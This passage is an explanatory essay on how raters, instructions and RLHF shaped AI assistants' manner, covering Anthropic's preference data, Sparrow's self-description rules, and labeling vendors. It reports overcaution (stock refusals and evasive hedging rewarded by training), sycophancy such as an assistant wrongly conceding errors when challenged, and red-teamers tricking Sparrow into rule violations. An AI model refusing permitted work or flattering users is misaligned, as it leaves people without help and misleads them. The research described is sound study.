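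The assistant should always be polite and friendly, and help as a friend or an expert would. Its manner should also fit the request. A user with a painful personal problem may need empathy, while one with a practical question probably wants a concise answer without "unnecessary chatter".

Anthropic gave workers an example of how to judge hedging, in which a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Giving an exact price is "a terrible response", because the model can't know it. Saying it can't help because it can't search the internet is a good response. A better one admits the same limit, recommends a search engine, and estimates a few hundred dollars from the distance. For more important or sensitive questions, Anthropic told workers that the assistant should be even humbler and encourage the user to seek expert advice.

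Under Anthropic's rule on self-description, the assistant could show empathy but should not claim "its own independent life". In Anthropic's example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the model replies that its son Cody, who knows a lot about animals, recommends doing it slowly. Anthropic labeled the answer misleading and dishonest, though the advice is fine. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent the select workers a Slack message suggesting that they ask the model who it was or whether it had a family, and nudge it toward saying that it was an AI. Red-teamers could pretend to be the model's old friends, and the model was supposed to correct them.

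The trained model mostly followed these rules. To avoid choosing flattering examples, Bai and colleagues generated 17 answers to each of a set of prompts and published the one their reward model ranked in the middle. One prompt, which Google had used to demonstrate LaMDA, asked whether the model had ever bullied anyone. LaMDA said it had insulted a girl's hair in first grade. Anthropic's model replied that it was just an AI assistant with no "independent volition". Asked who the most beautiful person was, it apologized and said it had no opinion on such matters. Yet it ended some advice about depression with "I truly care about you", which fits the permission to show empathy better than the claim to have no volition.

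The published excerpts don't include a rule against having opinions. The workers may have favored responses that disclaimed having opinions anyway, or the disclaimers may have come from the initial model.

### A character that came before the ratings

That model already behaved like an assistant. In 2021 Askell and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had prompted language models with several sample dialogues in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless, and the models wrote the assistant's next reply in the same manner. Anthropic then used context distillation, which trains a model to answer as if the dialogues were in its prompt when they are not. Bai and colleagues reported that the distilled model performed much like an ordinary model given the dialogues.

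At first, workers had access only to the distilled model, which was also the starting point for every RLHF run. The 52,000 helpfulness comparisons in the middle row of the table used the same model's answers, with an early reward model picking the best ones. Workers were therefore choosing between versions of a character that other people had written, and their early choices helped determine which versions they saw later.

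This limits what the ratings can explain. If both answers are polite, a worker's choice between them can't teach the model politeness, though it can teach one polite style over another. The comparisons could teach more about how the AI describes itself. The expanded instructions warn that it sometimes behaves as though it can go and fetch something or ask a colleague, so its character was evidently not yet consistent on this point and workers had differences to judge.

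The evidence on tone has the same problem. Bai and colleagues had models complete sentences about people of various races and religions, and found that the RLHF models wrote much more positively about every group than plain language models did. But the RLHF models had also learned from the sample dialogues, so the ratings may explain only part of the difference. The software that scored the sentences was also crude, and rated a respectful description of a skeptical atheist as almost entirely negative.

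### How refusals came to score well

Early in the project, many of the RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, the model would recommend therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues blamed the harmlessness data. Suppose a worker asks how to rob a bank, and the model gives two responses, a plan and "I can't answer that." The worker is looking for harm and picks the plan, so Anthropic records the refusal as the better answer. A stock refusal will win nearly every such comparison, and a model can learn it easily because it only has to recognize that a request is harmful.

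The researchers wanted the model to act as what they called a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. Their data had very few examples of such responses, especially after the first turn, because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer. The data trained the model to avoid harmful answers, which it could do by simply refusing. Some workers were also confused by having to provoke bad behavior while judging it, which led to errors.

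The training settings did little to restrain the habit. Anthropic set the weight of the penalty on drift from the starting model (beta in the earlier formula) at 0.001. OpenAI used 0.02, though the two companies' reward scales may differ. Drift usually stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 points of reward. When two answers differ by 0.1 points, raters prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They found that the model's scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the top of the range in the data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts could still rise.

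The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. In their experience, changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness could produce either a model that avoided every sensitive subject or one that almost always engaged. This observation is informal, but it is some of the best evidence so far about who controls hedging, since the researchers could change how evasive the assistant was without recruiting new workers or rewriting the labeling instructions.

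The expanded instructions may also have contributed to the therapy habit. They directed workers to favor answers that referred users to experts on sensitive questions, and a model could easily have learned to do the same with users who were merely annoyed.

The choices made for the helpfulness data seem to have discouraged admissions of ignorance. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons that researchers had written and found three in which it was confidently wrong, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted not knowing. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer apologizes for not knowing and suggests Google, and the other gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the fluent one. Three cases are very few, and the reward model had been trained only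 on model-written answers, so text by researchers may have been unlike its training data. Still, training on both collections gave an assistant an incentive to refuse requests that looked dangerous and to sound confident when answering the rest.

### One changed instruction

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that their earlier assistant had often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. They wrote that this happened because "evasiveness was rewarded as a response to harmful inputs by our crowdworkers". The data did reward evasiveness, but the workers had not necessarily liked the refusals. Anthropic had asked them to pick the worse answer and then assumed they approved of the other one.

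For the new work, the researchers told the workers who compared their finished models to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless. Suppose a user is furious with a colleague and asks how to get even. One model says it can't answer, and another suggests raising the matter with a manager. Both answers are harmless, so a worker judging only harmlessness has no clear reason to prefer the second, but a worker following the new instruction would choose it.

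The researchers expected a model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data to score far higher on harmlessness than one trained only on the helpfulness data. The gap was smaller than they expected, which they attributed to the instruction to prefer less evasive answers. Under that instruction, the model trained on both collections would have lost some comparisons that it had previously won by refusing. Isolating the effect would require the same workers to judge the same pairs under both instructions. But the explanation makes sense, and if it is right, a single sentence of guidance noticeably changed how harmless two finished models appeared to be.

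Because the instruction applied to the evaluation, it affected the two models' scores, not their behavior. Anthropic made its new assistant less evasive by replacing the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments (a method that comes up again with OpenAI's 2026 models). The model based its judgments on about ten written principles, which the researchers had chosen in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way. Workers preferred the resulting assistant to those trained on human harmlessness labels. The new instruction probably contributed to that result, since it told them to favor the quality that the researchers had set out to produce.

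### What the helpfulness choices rewarded

Asking raters why they chose an answer is slow and not very reliable, so researchers have tried to infer the reasons from the data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all tended to give way to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a preference for agreement in the feedback that could explain this behavior.

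"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. Each feature got a value of +1, 0 or -1. The paper then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. Like a reward model, the regression passes a score through a sigmoid function, but its score is a weighted sum of the features. Each weight belongs to a named feature, so readers can see what made an answer more likely to be chosen. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

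A single feature of an answer could shift the chance that a worker preferred it by up to about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Workers also tended to prefer truthful answers. Their preference for agreement was therefore modest, about as large as the 55% preference that RLHF could turn into a habit in the earlier worked example.

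Sharma and colleagues trained a model against the reward model for Claude 2, a later Anthropic assistant, and found that some forms of agreement with the user increased while others decreased. They also used the reward model to pick the best of several answers. The chosen answers were less truthful than those chosen when the reward model was first shown a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Claude 2's reward model was also trained on other data, so these results are only indirect evidence about the 2022 workers.

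The regression has limits. GPT-4's labels may be wrong, and an answer that matches the user's views may also be clearer or more relevant in ways that the 23 features miss. The workers also wrote the user's side of each conversation. When a worker says something true and prefers the answer that agrees, the regression counts this as matching the user's beliefs, even though the preference is reasonable.

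*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade 18,060 HH-RLHF comparisons in which the user had made at least one claim. The model judged whether the claim was sound and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding ties, workers chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time.

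They often had good reason to. The gap between the first two figures was 10.6 points overall, but 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. It fell from 12.5 points on low-stakes matters to 2.9 on high-stakes ones. This pattern doesn't fully justify the workers' choices, since the gap was 14.7 points for contested moral claims. It was 11.1 points for contested claims about the nature of AI, which suggests a slight pull toward describing the assistant the way the user already saw it.

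The researchers concluded that the data weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But they noted that a model could still learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where agreeing was right. Shapira and colleagues' experiment shows how optimization could strengthen that link on other questions. The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of nearly 400 test items, but the researchers had supplied many of those judgments themselves. A study of the comparisons also cannot show what any particular assistant learned from them.

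Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, looked for rewarded features without deciding in advance what they would be. They took 1,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF and had a language model propose features that set each answer apart from five others. After removing duplicates and rare features, they kept the 50 that most helped another model reproduce the original texts. GPT-4 then rated answers from 1 to 10 on each feature, and a linear model learned to predict the workers' choices by weighting those ratings. These are the ten largest weights.

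| Feature of the answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Includes educational content | 0.283 |
| Implies a misunderstanding | -0.215 |
| Has clear, distinct sections | 0.206 |
| Gives detailed explanations and examples | 0.197 |
| Conveys a polite acknowledgment | 0.187 |
| Focuses on human behavior and nationality | -0.122 |
| Refers directly to external resources | -0.103 |
| Addresses the user directly and personally | -0.097 |
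| Uses parallel structure for clarity | 0.087 |
| Uses a first-person perspective | -0.079 |

Workers seem to have liked an assistant that was polite, explained things, and didn't talk much about itself. The positive weight on polite acknowledgment fits Anthropic's instruction to reward politeness, and the negative weight on external resources fits its warning about invented web links. However, Bai and colleagues had noticed that workers often preferred answers with dead links. Both observations can be true if dead links tended to appear in long, detailed answers that workers preferred for other reasons.

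The first-person result may reflect workers' dislike of unhelpful answers rather than of the pronoun, because refusals and admissions of ignorance usually begin with "I". The label "implies a misunderstanding" is also ambiguous. It could describe an answer based on a misreading of the question or one that told the user he was mistaken, and only the second would be evidence about flattery. Bravansky and colleagues warned that such labels can mislead without human context.

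The full set of 50 features predicted 68.1% of choices, slightly fewer than the 68.9% predicted by 14 features that experts had written by hand. Bravansky and colleagues also chose the features for how well they described preferred answers, not for how well they distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. The method could therefore miss traits that appeared mainly in answers workers disliked, which might include excessive hedging.

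### Whether other raters would have chosen the same

If about 20 people made most of the choices, their quirks might have affected the result. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check. In the study, 300 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, judged 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data, with three raters per comparison and instructions adapted from Anthropic's. The new raters matched the original choices 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

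The new raters didn't agree much with one another either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a choice between two equally popular options, that means agreement on about 62% of pairs. They agreed with Anthropic's workers almost as often, 59% of the time, as one would expect if both groups had roughly the same taste and applied it inconsistently. This also fits the success of the reward model, which predicted the workers' choices about 72% of the time. A model that has learned the common taste can predict choices better than any single person, because it doesn't share that person's inconsistency. But the 59% match is low enough that the original workers could still have shared a small quirk, such as a liking for one style of greeting. Each original comparison had only one rater, so nobody can measure how consistent those workers were.

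De Langis and colleagues also recorded how people read by blurring the text and having participants reveal it with the mouse, which is slower and less natural than ordinary reading. Participants often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped more words toward the end of an answer, and on average they skipped more words in the answer they rejected (about 22) than in the one they chose (about 16). If Anthropic's workers read the same way, they were more likely to notice a friendly opening than a caveat in the last sentence.

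## DeepMind's Sparrow and the rules on self-description

Anthropic told its workers that the assistant should not claim a life of its own, but each worker recorded only which of two answers was better overall. A worker who liked the advice from the imaginary son Cody could still pick that answer, which would have trained the reward model to score answers with invented sons slightly higher. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI research company, tried collecting such judgments separately. It wrote a list of rules for a chat assistant called Sparrow, several of them about what the assistant could say about itself, and asked raters about one rule at a time. *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow as a research model and a proof of concept. Sparrow could search Google and support its answers with passages from the web.

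### What Sparrow was not to claim

The rules on self-description covered five things. The sample answers in the table are invented illustrations.

| Rule | An answer that would break it |
|---|---|
| Don't claim a body or the ability to move | "Let me stretch my legs first." |
| Don't claim to act in the world beyond writing replies | "I've emailed the restaurant for you." |
| Don't claim preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs | "I love that film." |
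| Don't claim a human identity or life history | "I grew up in Leeds with two sisters." |
| Don't build a relationship with the user | "Tell me anything. I'll always be here for you." |

One of DeepMind's rules for Sparrow was "Do not pretend to have a human identity", which barred it from claiming a birthplace, family, memories, gender or age.

DeepMind could check most of these claims. Sparrow has no legs or sisters, and a log would show that it had sent no email. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model has feelings. An assistant could break the rule against building a relationship without making any false statements.

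The rule is very broad because it bans opinions as well as feelings. If a user asks which of two logos is easier to read, a rater has to decide whether "the one on the left" is an opinion. Raters who think it is will teach the model to withhold ordinary judgments, so a rule about self-description can also produce hedging. Raters must also decide whether a polite phrase like "I'm happy to help" claims a feeling.

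The DeepMind team drew the rules from existing work on the harms of language models and from talks with experts. A year earlier, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had set out the case against human-like self-description, with the example of a chatbot that tells an anxious user it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioral therapy. People who think of a system as human-like may overestimate what it can do, trust it blindly, or ask it for psychotherapy that it can't provide. They can do this without believing that it is human, since users respond more socially to a more human-like chatbot even when they know that it is a chatbot. If that is right, telling users once that they are talking to a machine won't remove the risk, so there is reason to restrict claims of feeling as well as claims of being a person.

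Raters had no part in choosing the rules. DeepMind called them preliminary and wrote that a better set would need input from policymakers, social scientists, ethicists and a diverse range of users and affected groups.

### Judging one rule at a time

DeepMind's raters, whom it called study participants, did two kinds of work. For the preference data, they saw several answers to the same question and picked the one they liked most. Some answers came with evidence from the web and others didn't, so the choices also taught the model when to provide evidence. For the rule data, a participant received one rule and tried to trick the model into breaking it, perhaps by asking where it had gone to school. Raters then judged whether the model had broken the rule.

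The researchers trained a separate model on each kind of judgment. The preference model scored how much people would like an answer. The rule model took the text of a rule along with the conversation and estimated how likely it was that the answer broke the rule, so DeepMind didn't need a new model for each rule. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Sparrow on both counts. In simplified form:

`total reward = preference score - w × P(the answer breaks the rule)`

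The developer chooses the weight w. Suppose a user asks whether the assistant gets lonely, and the two candidate answers are "Sometimes, so I'm glad you're here" and "No, I'm a computer program." If 60% of raters prefer the lonely answer, its preference score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the rule model's estimated chance of a violation is 90% for the lonely answer and 5% for the denial, the penalty favors the denial by 0.85 × w. After the penalty, the denial scores about 0.44 higher at w = 1, but the lonely answer scores higher at any weight below about 0.48. With a beta of 0.2, a lead of 0.44 multiplies the odds of the denial over the lonely answer by about nine.

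The raters in this example prefer the lonely answer, but the assistant still learns to deny being lonely. If raters had given only a single overall preference, their taste would have decided the outcome unless the instructions had persuaded them to set it aside. With separate questions, raters can report their taste and apply the rule without weighing one against the other, and the developer sets the balance by choosing w.

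Asking raters about one rule at a time also produces more evidence about rare behavior. Suppose an assistant invents a life history in one of every 200 ordinary answers. In 10,000 comparisons of two answers, only about 100 answers would contain such an invention, and raters may have chosen between those answers for unrelated reasons. DeepMind's original dialogue model broke the rules in roughly a quarter of attempts to trick it. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 2,400 violations across all the rules, each with a rater's judgment about a particular rule.

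DeepMind described the participants only briefly in its announcement and did not give their number, ages or nationalities. It did say that the work focused on an English-speaking agent and that other languages and cultures needed further study. For some of the rules, who is in the pool may matter less than it did for Anthropic's helpfulness data, because almost anyone can tell that "I grew up in Leeds" claims a childhood. It probably matters more for judging "I'm happy to help" or deciding when friendliness becomes an attempt to build a relationship. Coyne classed Sparrow's raters as sources of evidence, which fits the rule verdicts, where raters report whether something happened.

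### Results

Participants who tried to trick the trained Sparrow into breaking its rules succeeded 8% of the time, and roughly three times as often with the original dialogue model. They still preferred Sparrow's answers to those of the baseline models more often than not. When they asked a factual question, they judged Sparrow's answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

With Sparrow's 8% violation rate, a user who tried to trick it ten times would get at least one violation 57% of the time, assuming each attempt had the same independent chance of success. With the original model, the figure would be about 94%. Most users aren't trying to trick the assistant, so the rate in ordinary conversation should be lower.

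The 8% covers all the rules, including those against threats, insults and medical advice, so it doesn't show how well Sparrow followed the rules on self-description. The comparison with the original model also reflects everything DeepMind changed. Some of the improvement could have come from the preference training, because people may dislike threats and insults even without a rule against them. The case for the rules' influence is stronger for claims of loneliness or friendship, because people may well like those.

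In one of DeepMind's published examples, a user asked Sparrow several questions about the International Space Station, then asked whether it would go to space. It replied, "No, I'm not a person. I'm a computer program, so I can't go anywhere!" DeepMind presented this as Sparrow following the human-identity rule. No rule on self-description called for cheerfulness, and a flat denial would have complied equally well, so the breezy tone must have come from the preference data, the starting model or the prompt. This is a single chosen example, but it illustrates how instructions can fix the content of a self-description and leave its tone to other influences.

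The researchers also found that Sparrow could show distributional biases even though it had learned to follow the rules. These biases appear across many answers, as when a model makes most of the nurses in its stories women. A rule about stereotypes can't easily correct them when raters apply it to single conversations, because each story might be unobjectionable on its own.

### The same rules in Claude's training

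Sparrow was a research project, but its rules influenced Claude, Anthropic's commercial assistant. *Claude's Constitution* (2023) lists the principles that Anthropic used for AI feedback when it trained Claude. Anthropic credited Sparrow's rules as the inspiration for 11 of the 58 principles, and three of those 11 repeat DeepMind's rules on self-description almost word for word. Four principles outside those 11 also concern self-description, including one that favors the answer that most accurately represents the assistant as an AI system.

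The change in format matters more than the small changes in wording. Sparrow's raters decided whether an answer broke a rule, while Claude's AI feedback compared two answers and chose the one "least likely to imply that you have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". A comparison produces a winner even when both answers are acceptable. If a user asks which logo is easier to read, both "The one on the left" and "As an AI, I have no preference, but the one on the left has more contrast" could comply with DeepMind's rule, but the disclaimer should win under Anthropic's principle. Over thousands of comparisons, this could train an assistant to disclaim opinions at every opportunity, well beyond what DeepMind's rule required.

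The model used one principle at a time, and if each was equally likely to come up, one of the seven on self-description would have applied in about one comparison in eight. Some of the other principles favored friendly, amiable answers. One favored an answer implying that the AI "only has desires for the good of humanity", while another favored an answer that avoided implying it had any desire or emotion. An assistant that says it wants humanity to flourish satisfies the first of these two principles but not the second. Anthropic reported no measurements of how any of the principles changed Claude's self-description.

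Still, Anthropic's experience supports the view that written guidance controls a model's manner. When its models became judgmental or annoying, the company added principles against sounding preachy or condescending. It wrote that developers can typically discourage a behavior they dislike by writing a principle against it. It also found that longer, more specific principles tended to work less well than broad ones. According to Fortune (2026), the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 also relies on broad principles, so that models can exercise judgment in new situations.

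### "As an AI language model"

ChatGPT appeared about two months after Sparrow and soon became known for a similar habit. On February 19, 2023, Temple (2023), in *Interviews with ChatGPT*, asked the chatbot how it was, and the reply began "As an artificial intelligence language model, I do not have feelings". Sparrow's rules would explain such an answer, but they were DeepMind's rules, and the instructions that OpenAI had published for InstructGPT and for contested topics do not cover self-description. OpenAI had time to borrow the idea, but that is not evidence that it did.

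OpenAI complained in its launch post that the model overused the phrase, but the post doesn't establish who first wrote the sentence or whether anyone told the trainers to reward it. Three explanations fit these facts, and they predict somewhat different behavior.

If OpenAI had given trainers a rule like Sparrow's, the disclaimer should appear mainly when users ask about feelings, opinions or identity, and its wording could vary. If the model had copied a sentence from demonstrations, the wording should be nearly fixed. If trainers had rewarded length or caution, the disclaimer should appear in all sorts of answers, even where it's irrelevant. There is some evidence for each explanation. Temple's question was about feelings and the GDELT Project's was about an opinion, which fits a rule. OpenAI's complaint about overuse fits a general reward for extra sentences. The phrase OpenAI described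 mentioned a language model "trained by OpenAI", while the versions Temple and the GDELT Project received left out the company, which is slight evidence against a single memorized sentence. But OpenAI had updated the model by then, and a few answers aren't enough to decide between the explanations.

OpenAI could test these explanations with records it presumably has, by counting the phrase in the trainers' demonstrations, in the answers of the model trained only on those demonstrations, and in the final model's answers. If the phrase was already common in the demonstrations, it came from the people who wrote them or the model whose suggestions they used. If it was rare there and common after RLHF, the reward model amplified it, and the trainers' comparisons of answers with and without the phrase would show how strongly they preferred it.

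It is harder to tell whether later assistants learned the phrase from raters. According to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, a Twitter user searched Amazon for the phrase on April 21, 2023, and found reviews and product descriptions that ChatGPT had apparently written. Once people had posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web, other developers could collect the disclaimer in their pretraining text. An assistant that began a reply this way in 2024 might have learned to do so without any rater's help.

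### What an instructed denial of feeling is worth

Sparrow's rules, and Claude's principles after them, penalize any claim to have feelings, whether or not it is true. Critics object that the resulting denial therefore reveals nothing about the model. Bayes' rule makes the objection precise:

`odds of feelings after a denial = odds before × P(denial if it has feelings) / P(denial if it has none)`

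If training makes the denial 99% likely in both cases, the fraction equals 1, so the denial reflects the developer's policy and shouldn't change anyone's mind. Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2022) published an early version of this complaint. The author wrote that ChatGPT was "not allowed to tell us how it feels about anything" and asked it for poems instead. They also argued that secrecy about the layers behind ChatGPT's output reflected too much concern about misuse and too little about the risk that people wouldn't understand what they were building.

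Changes in policy since then support the critics. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, described the company's aim for ChatGPT to be warm without implying an inner life, so it wasn't to have a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death. But if someone asked how it was doing, it would probably reply "I'm doing well", because that's small talk, instead of reminding the user that it was "just" a language model with no feelings. Temple had asked almost the same question in 2023 and got that reminder. The answer changed because OpenAI had changed what it considered a good answer, not because ChatGPT had acquired feelings, and the company's 2026 instructions still forbid claims of human experience.

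However, removing the training against claiming feelings wouldn't make the assistant's reports trustworthy. People with feelings wrote nearly all of the pretraining text, so a model that imitates them will tend to claim feelings whether it has any or not. LaMDA, for example, told a story about insulting a classmate in first grade, which can't have happened. The fraction in Bayes' rule is close to 1 for those claims too. The same is true of the poems, since a request for a poem about the estate tax prompts the model to write with feeling.

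Defenders of the rules can therefore reply that, since neither answer is informative, the developer should choose the one that misleads users less. Their case is strongest for invented life histories, which are false. For claims about feelings, it depends on how users respond. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) found that writers on the subject worry that simulated empathy and care lead people to disclose more, rely on the system and lower their guard, which they discuss as deception, manipulation and exploitation. They warn that this could delay help-seeking and cause emotional dependency. These are mostly arguments about possible harms, without measurements of how often they occur. The review also covers possible benefits.

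Rules on single answers may also miss much of the harm. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) locates that harm in the pattern of exchanges, since each reply can be warm and appropriate while the whole sequence changes a user's beliefs and attachments. An assistant could deny having feelings every time someone asked and still encourage dependence by always being patient and available. DeepMind's rule against building a relationship addresses this more directly than its rule against claiming feelings, but it is hard for a rater judging one conversation to enforce.

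A flat "I don't have feelings" can also mislead users if they take it as an established fact. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues for describing AI systems by how they are organized and what they have demonstrably done, which would favor a narrower answer. Sparrow gave that kind of answer when asked how to hotwire a car, saying that it "was trained not to give any advice that could lead to breaking the law". That is true, and DeepMind could verify it. An assistant could similarly say that it is a computer program, that its developer trained it not to claim feelings, and that its own statements about feelings aren't good evidence of whether it has them. Users would not be misled into thinking it was a person, but raters who had to pick the answer they liked most might find it long.

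## Labeling vendors and the dispute over the word "delve"

Developers often reach raters through vendors. OpenAI found InstructGPT's raters through Upwork and Scale AI, but its researchers screened them and answered their questions directly. A vendor can instead recruit, test and pay the raters, explain the developer's instructions, review their work, and decide who stays on the project. Raters may then learn what a good answer looks like from the tasks a reviewer rejects as well as from the developer's guidelines.

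### How vendors manage raters

Vendors recruit largely online. Scale AI has used its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier, and Surge AI runs one called DataAnnotation. The journalists Arends and Cleary collected thousands of job postings from Mindrift, a subsidiary of the data company Toloka that advertises small labeling tasks as AI training or tutoring. One worker told them that "if you're not fast enough you don't land the project". When projects go to whoever answers first, the make-up of the rater pool depends partly on who is online and needs work that day.

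Pay varies widely by country. TIME reported that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, earned less than $2 an hour labeling text for OpenAI. Sama replied that it paid the equivalent of $210 to $323 a month, according to African Arguments' *The invisible labour of Africa in the Digital Revolution*.

Conditions in the United States also appear to be poor. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

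Many workers get an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who did said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that unclear evaluation metrics reduce workers' control over their work, and that losing access to work makes it harder for them to make ends meet. A rater who doesn't know how reviewers will grade a task, and who could lose the project over it, has good reason to guess what the reviewer wants. In Coyne's terms, such a rater is an extension of the reviewer, whatever role the developer intended.

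The survey is limited as evidence about assistants. Its publishers campaign for these workers, and its 160 respondents can't represent a workforce spread over many countries. The respondents also did many kinds of data work, including rating search results, and nobody compared the labels of hurried raters with those of unhurried ones. But the complaint about time fits de Langis and colleagues' reading experiment, where people often chose an answer before they had finished reading it.

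### One vendor's advice on instructions

Raters' instructions are usually confidential, but Mercor, a vendor that has also worked on ChatGPT, has published advice for clients on writing them. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* says the instructions will change after the first few tasks, because raters will find cases the writers didn't foresee. It recommends logging each question and its answer in a spreadsheet instead of leaving clarifications in a Slack channel, where newcomers can't easily find them. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on chat rooms in 2022.

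Mercor also advises numbering each version of the instructions and recording which version applied to each task. Without that record, a developer may train a model on labels that follow a discarded rule, or penalize raters for following the rule in force at the time. The record would also let a developer compare labels from before and after a change to a clause about tone, which would help show how instructions shape an assistant's personality.

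The advice includes a sample style guide for a general chatbot. The tone should be polite and professional, "neither too formal nor too casual", with little humor and friendly but not excessive enthusiasm. In one bad example, the chatbot tells a stressed user, "Just chill out, have some fun, and don't worry about it!" The writer should also avoid the first person unless the client asks for it, so "I think photosynthesis is really interesting" is wrong. That rule doesn't mention self-description, but it would keep most claims of opinion or feeling out of the demonstrations. The sample guide has no rule about expressing uncertainty. In its section on language, the good and bad examples are identical, so raters couldn't learn from them what to avoid.

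Reviewers then grade each piece of work with a rubric that includes accuracy, relevance, clarity, formatting and tone. In the sample rubric, a tone completely inconsistent with the style guide is a major error, and Mercor suggests, as one possible rule, rejecting any task with a major error. Under that rule, reviewers could reject an accurate answer for its tone alone. Mercor tells clients that models pick up the stylistic preferences people introduce during ranking and fine-tuning. This claim is based on a vendor's sales experience rather than a measurement, though it is consistent with how RLHF works.

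The sample rubric also counts British spelling as a minor error. A Nigerian or Indian rater who writes "colour" would lose marks, which complicates any theory that raters' own English passes directly into the model.

### Why people blamed African raters for "delve"

The best-known theory of that kind is about the word "delve". In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that he had received an email containing the word and took this as a sign that ChatGPT had written the email. TheCable, a Nigerian news site, reported that many Nigerians objected. Ugwuanyi (2026) quotes several replies in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. One said that Nigerians had used most of these supposed AI words in formal writing before AI existed. Another said that people who learn English at school often pick up "written-first" words.

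About a week later the journalist Alex Hern offered an explanation in The Guardian, which Ugwuanyi quotes and disputes. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that workers in Nigeria had supplied training examples, resulting in a system that "writes slightly like an African". The same day Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, made a similar argument on LinkedIn and extended it to tone. He wondered whether ChatGPT's emails were overly polite because of its Nigerian annotators, since elaborate greetings and praise may be common in Nigerian culture.

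The theory holds only if ChatGPT uses "delve" unusually often and Nigerians or Kenyans did a good share of the work that taught it to write. Those workers must also use or like the word more than other raters would, and training must have passed that preference on to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT did overuse "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, studied 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and listed 50 words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind early ChatGPT, summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in the model's abstracts than in the human ones. Their counts for "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" add up to about 218 uses per million words for GPT-3.5 and fewer than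 two for PubMed.

"Delve" attracted attention partly because it had been rare. Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* counted 629 PubMed citations with a form of "delve" in 2022 and 5,526 in part of 2024, but "explore" appeared in 108,616 that year. Ugwuanyi cites one list of ChatGPT's favorite words in which "explore" came first and "delve" ninth.

### What the Kenyan workers labeled

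The Kenyan part of the theory is based on Sama, whose contract with OpenAI had been in the news since early 2023. TIME reported that Richard Mathenge and dozens of colleagues spent months reading and classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse. According to TIME's investigation, as quoted in a post on the Nexa mailing list, OpenAI wanted labeled examples to teach an AI tool to detect such text.

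This labeling differed from writing demonstrations or ranking answers. A worker who marks a passage as hate speech doesn't write prose for the model to imitate or choose between an answer that "delves into" a subject and one that "looks at" it. The labels could still have affected the assistant's manner through its refusals and warnings. Kantrowitz, who interviewed Mathenge, credits the team with ChatGPT's refusal to write the explicit scenes they had labeled and with its warnings about potentially illegal sexual acts. But a detector that flags abuse has no basis for favoring one verb over another.

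Other people in Kenya or Nigeria may have written or ranked answers for OpenAI through a different vendor. But about half of InstructGPT's raters answered a survey, and none of them were Nigerian or Kenyan. OpenAI did not say in its launch post for ChatGPT where the trainers lived. So the theory's premise about who taught ChatGPT to write is unproven, and the little evidence available counts against it.

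### Where people use the word

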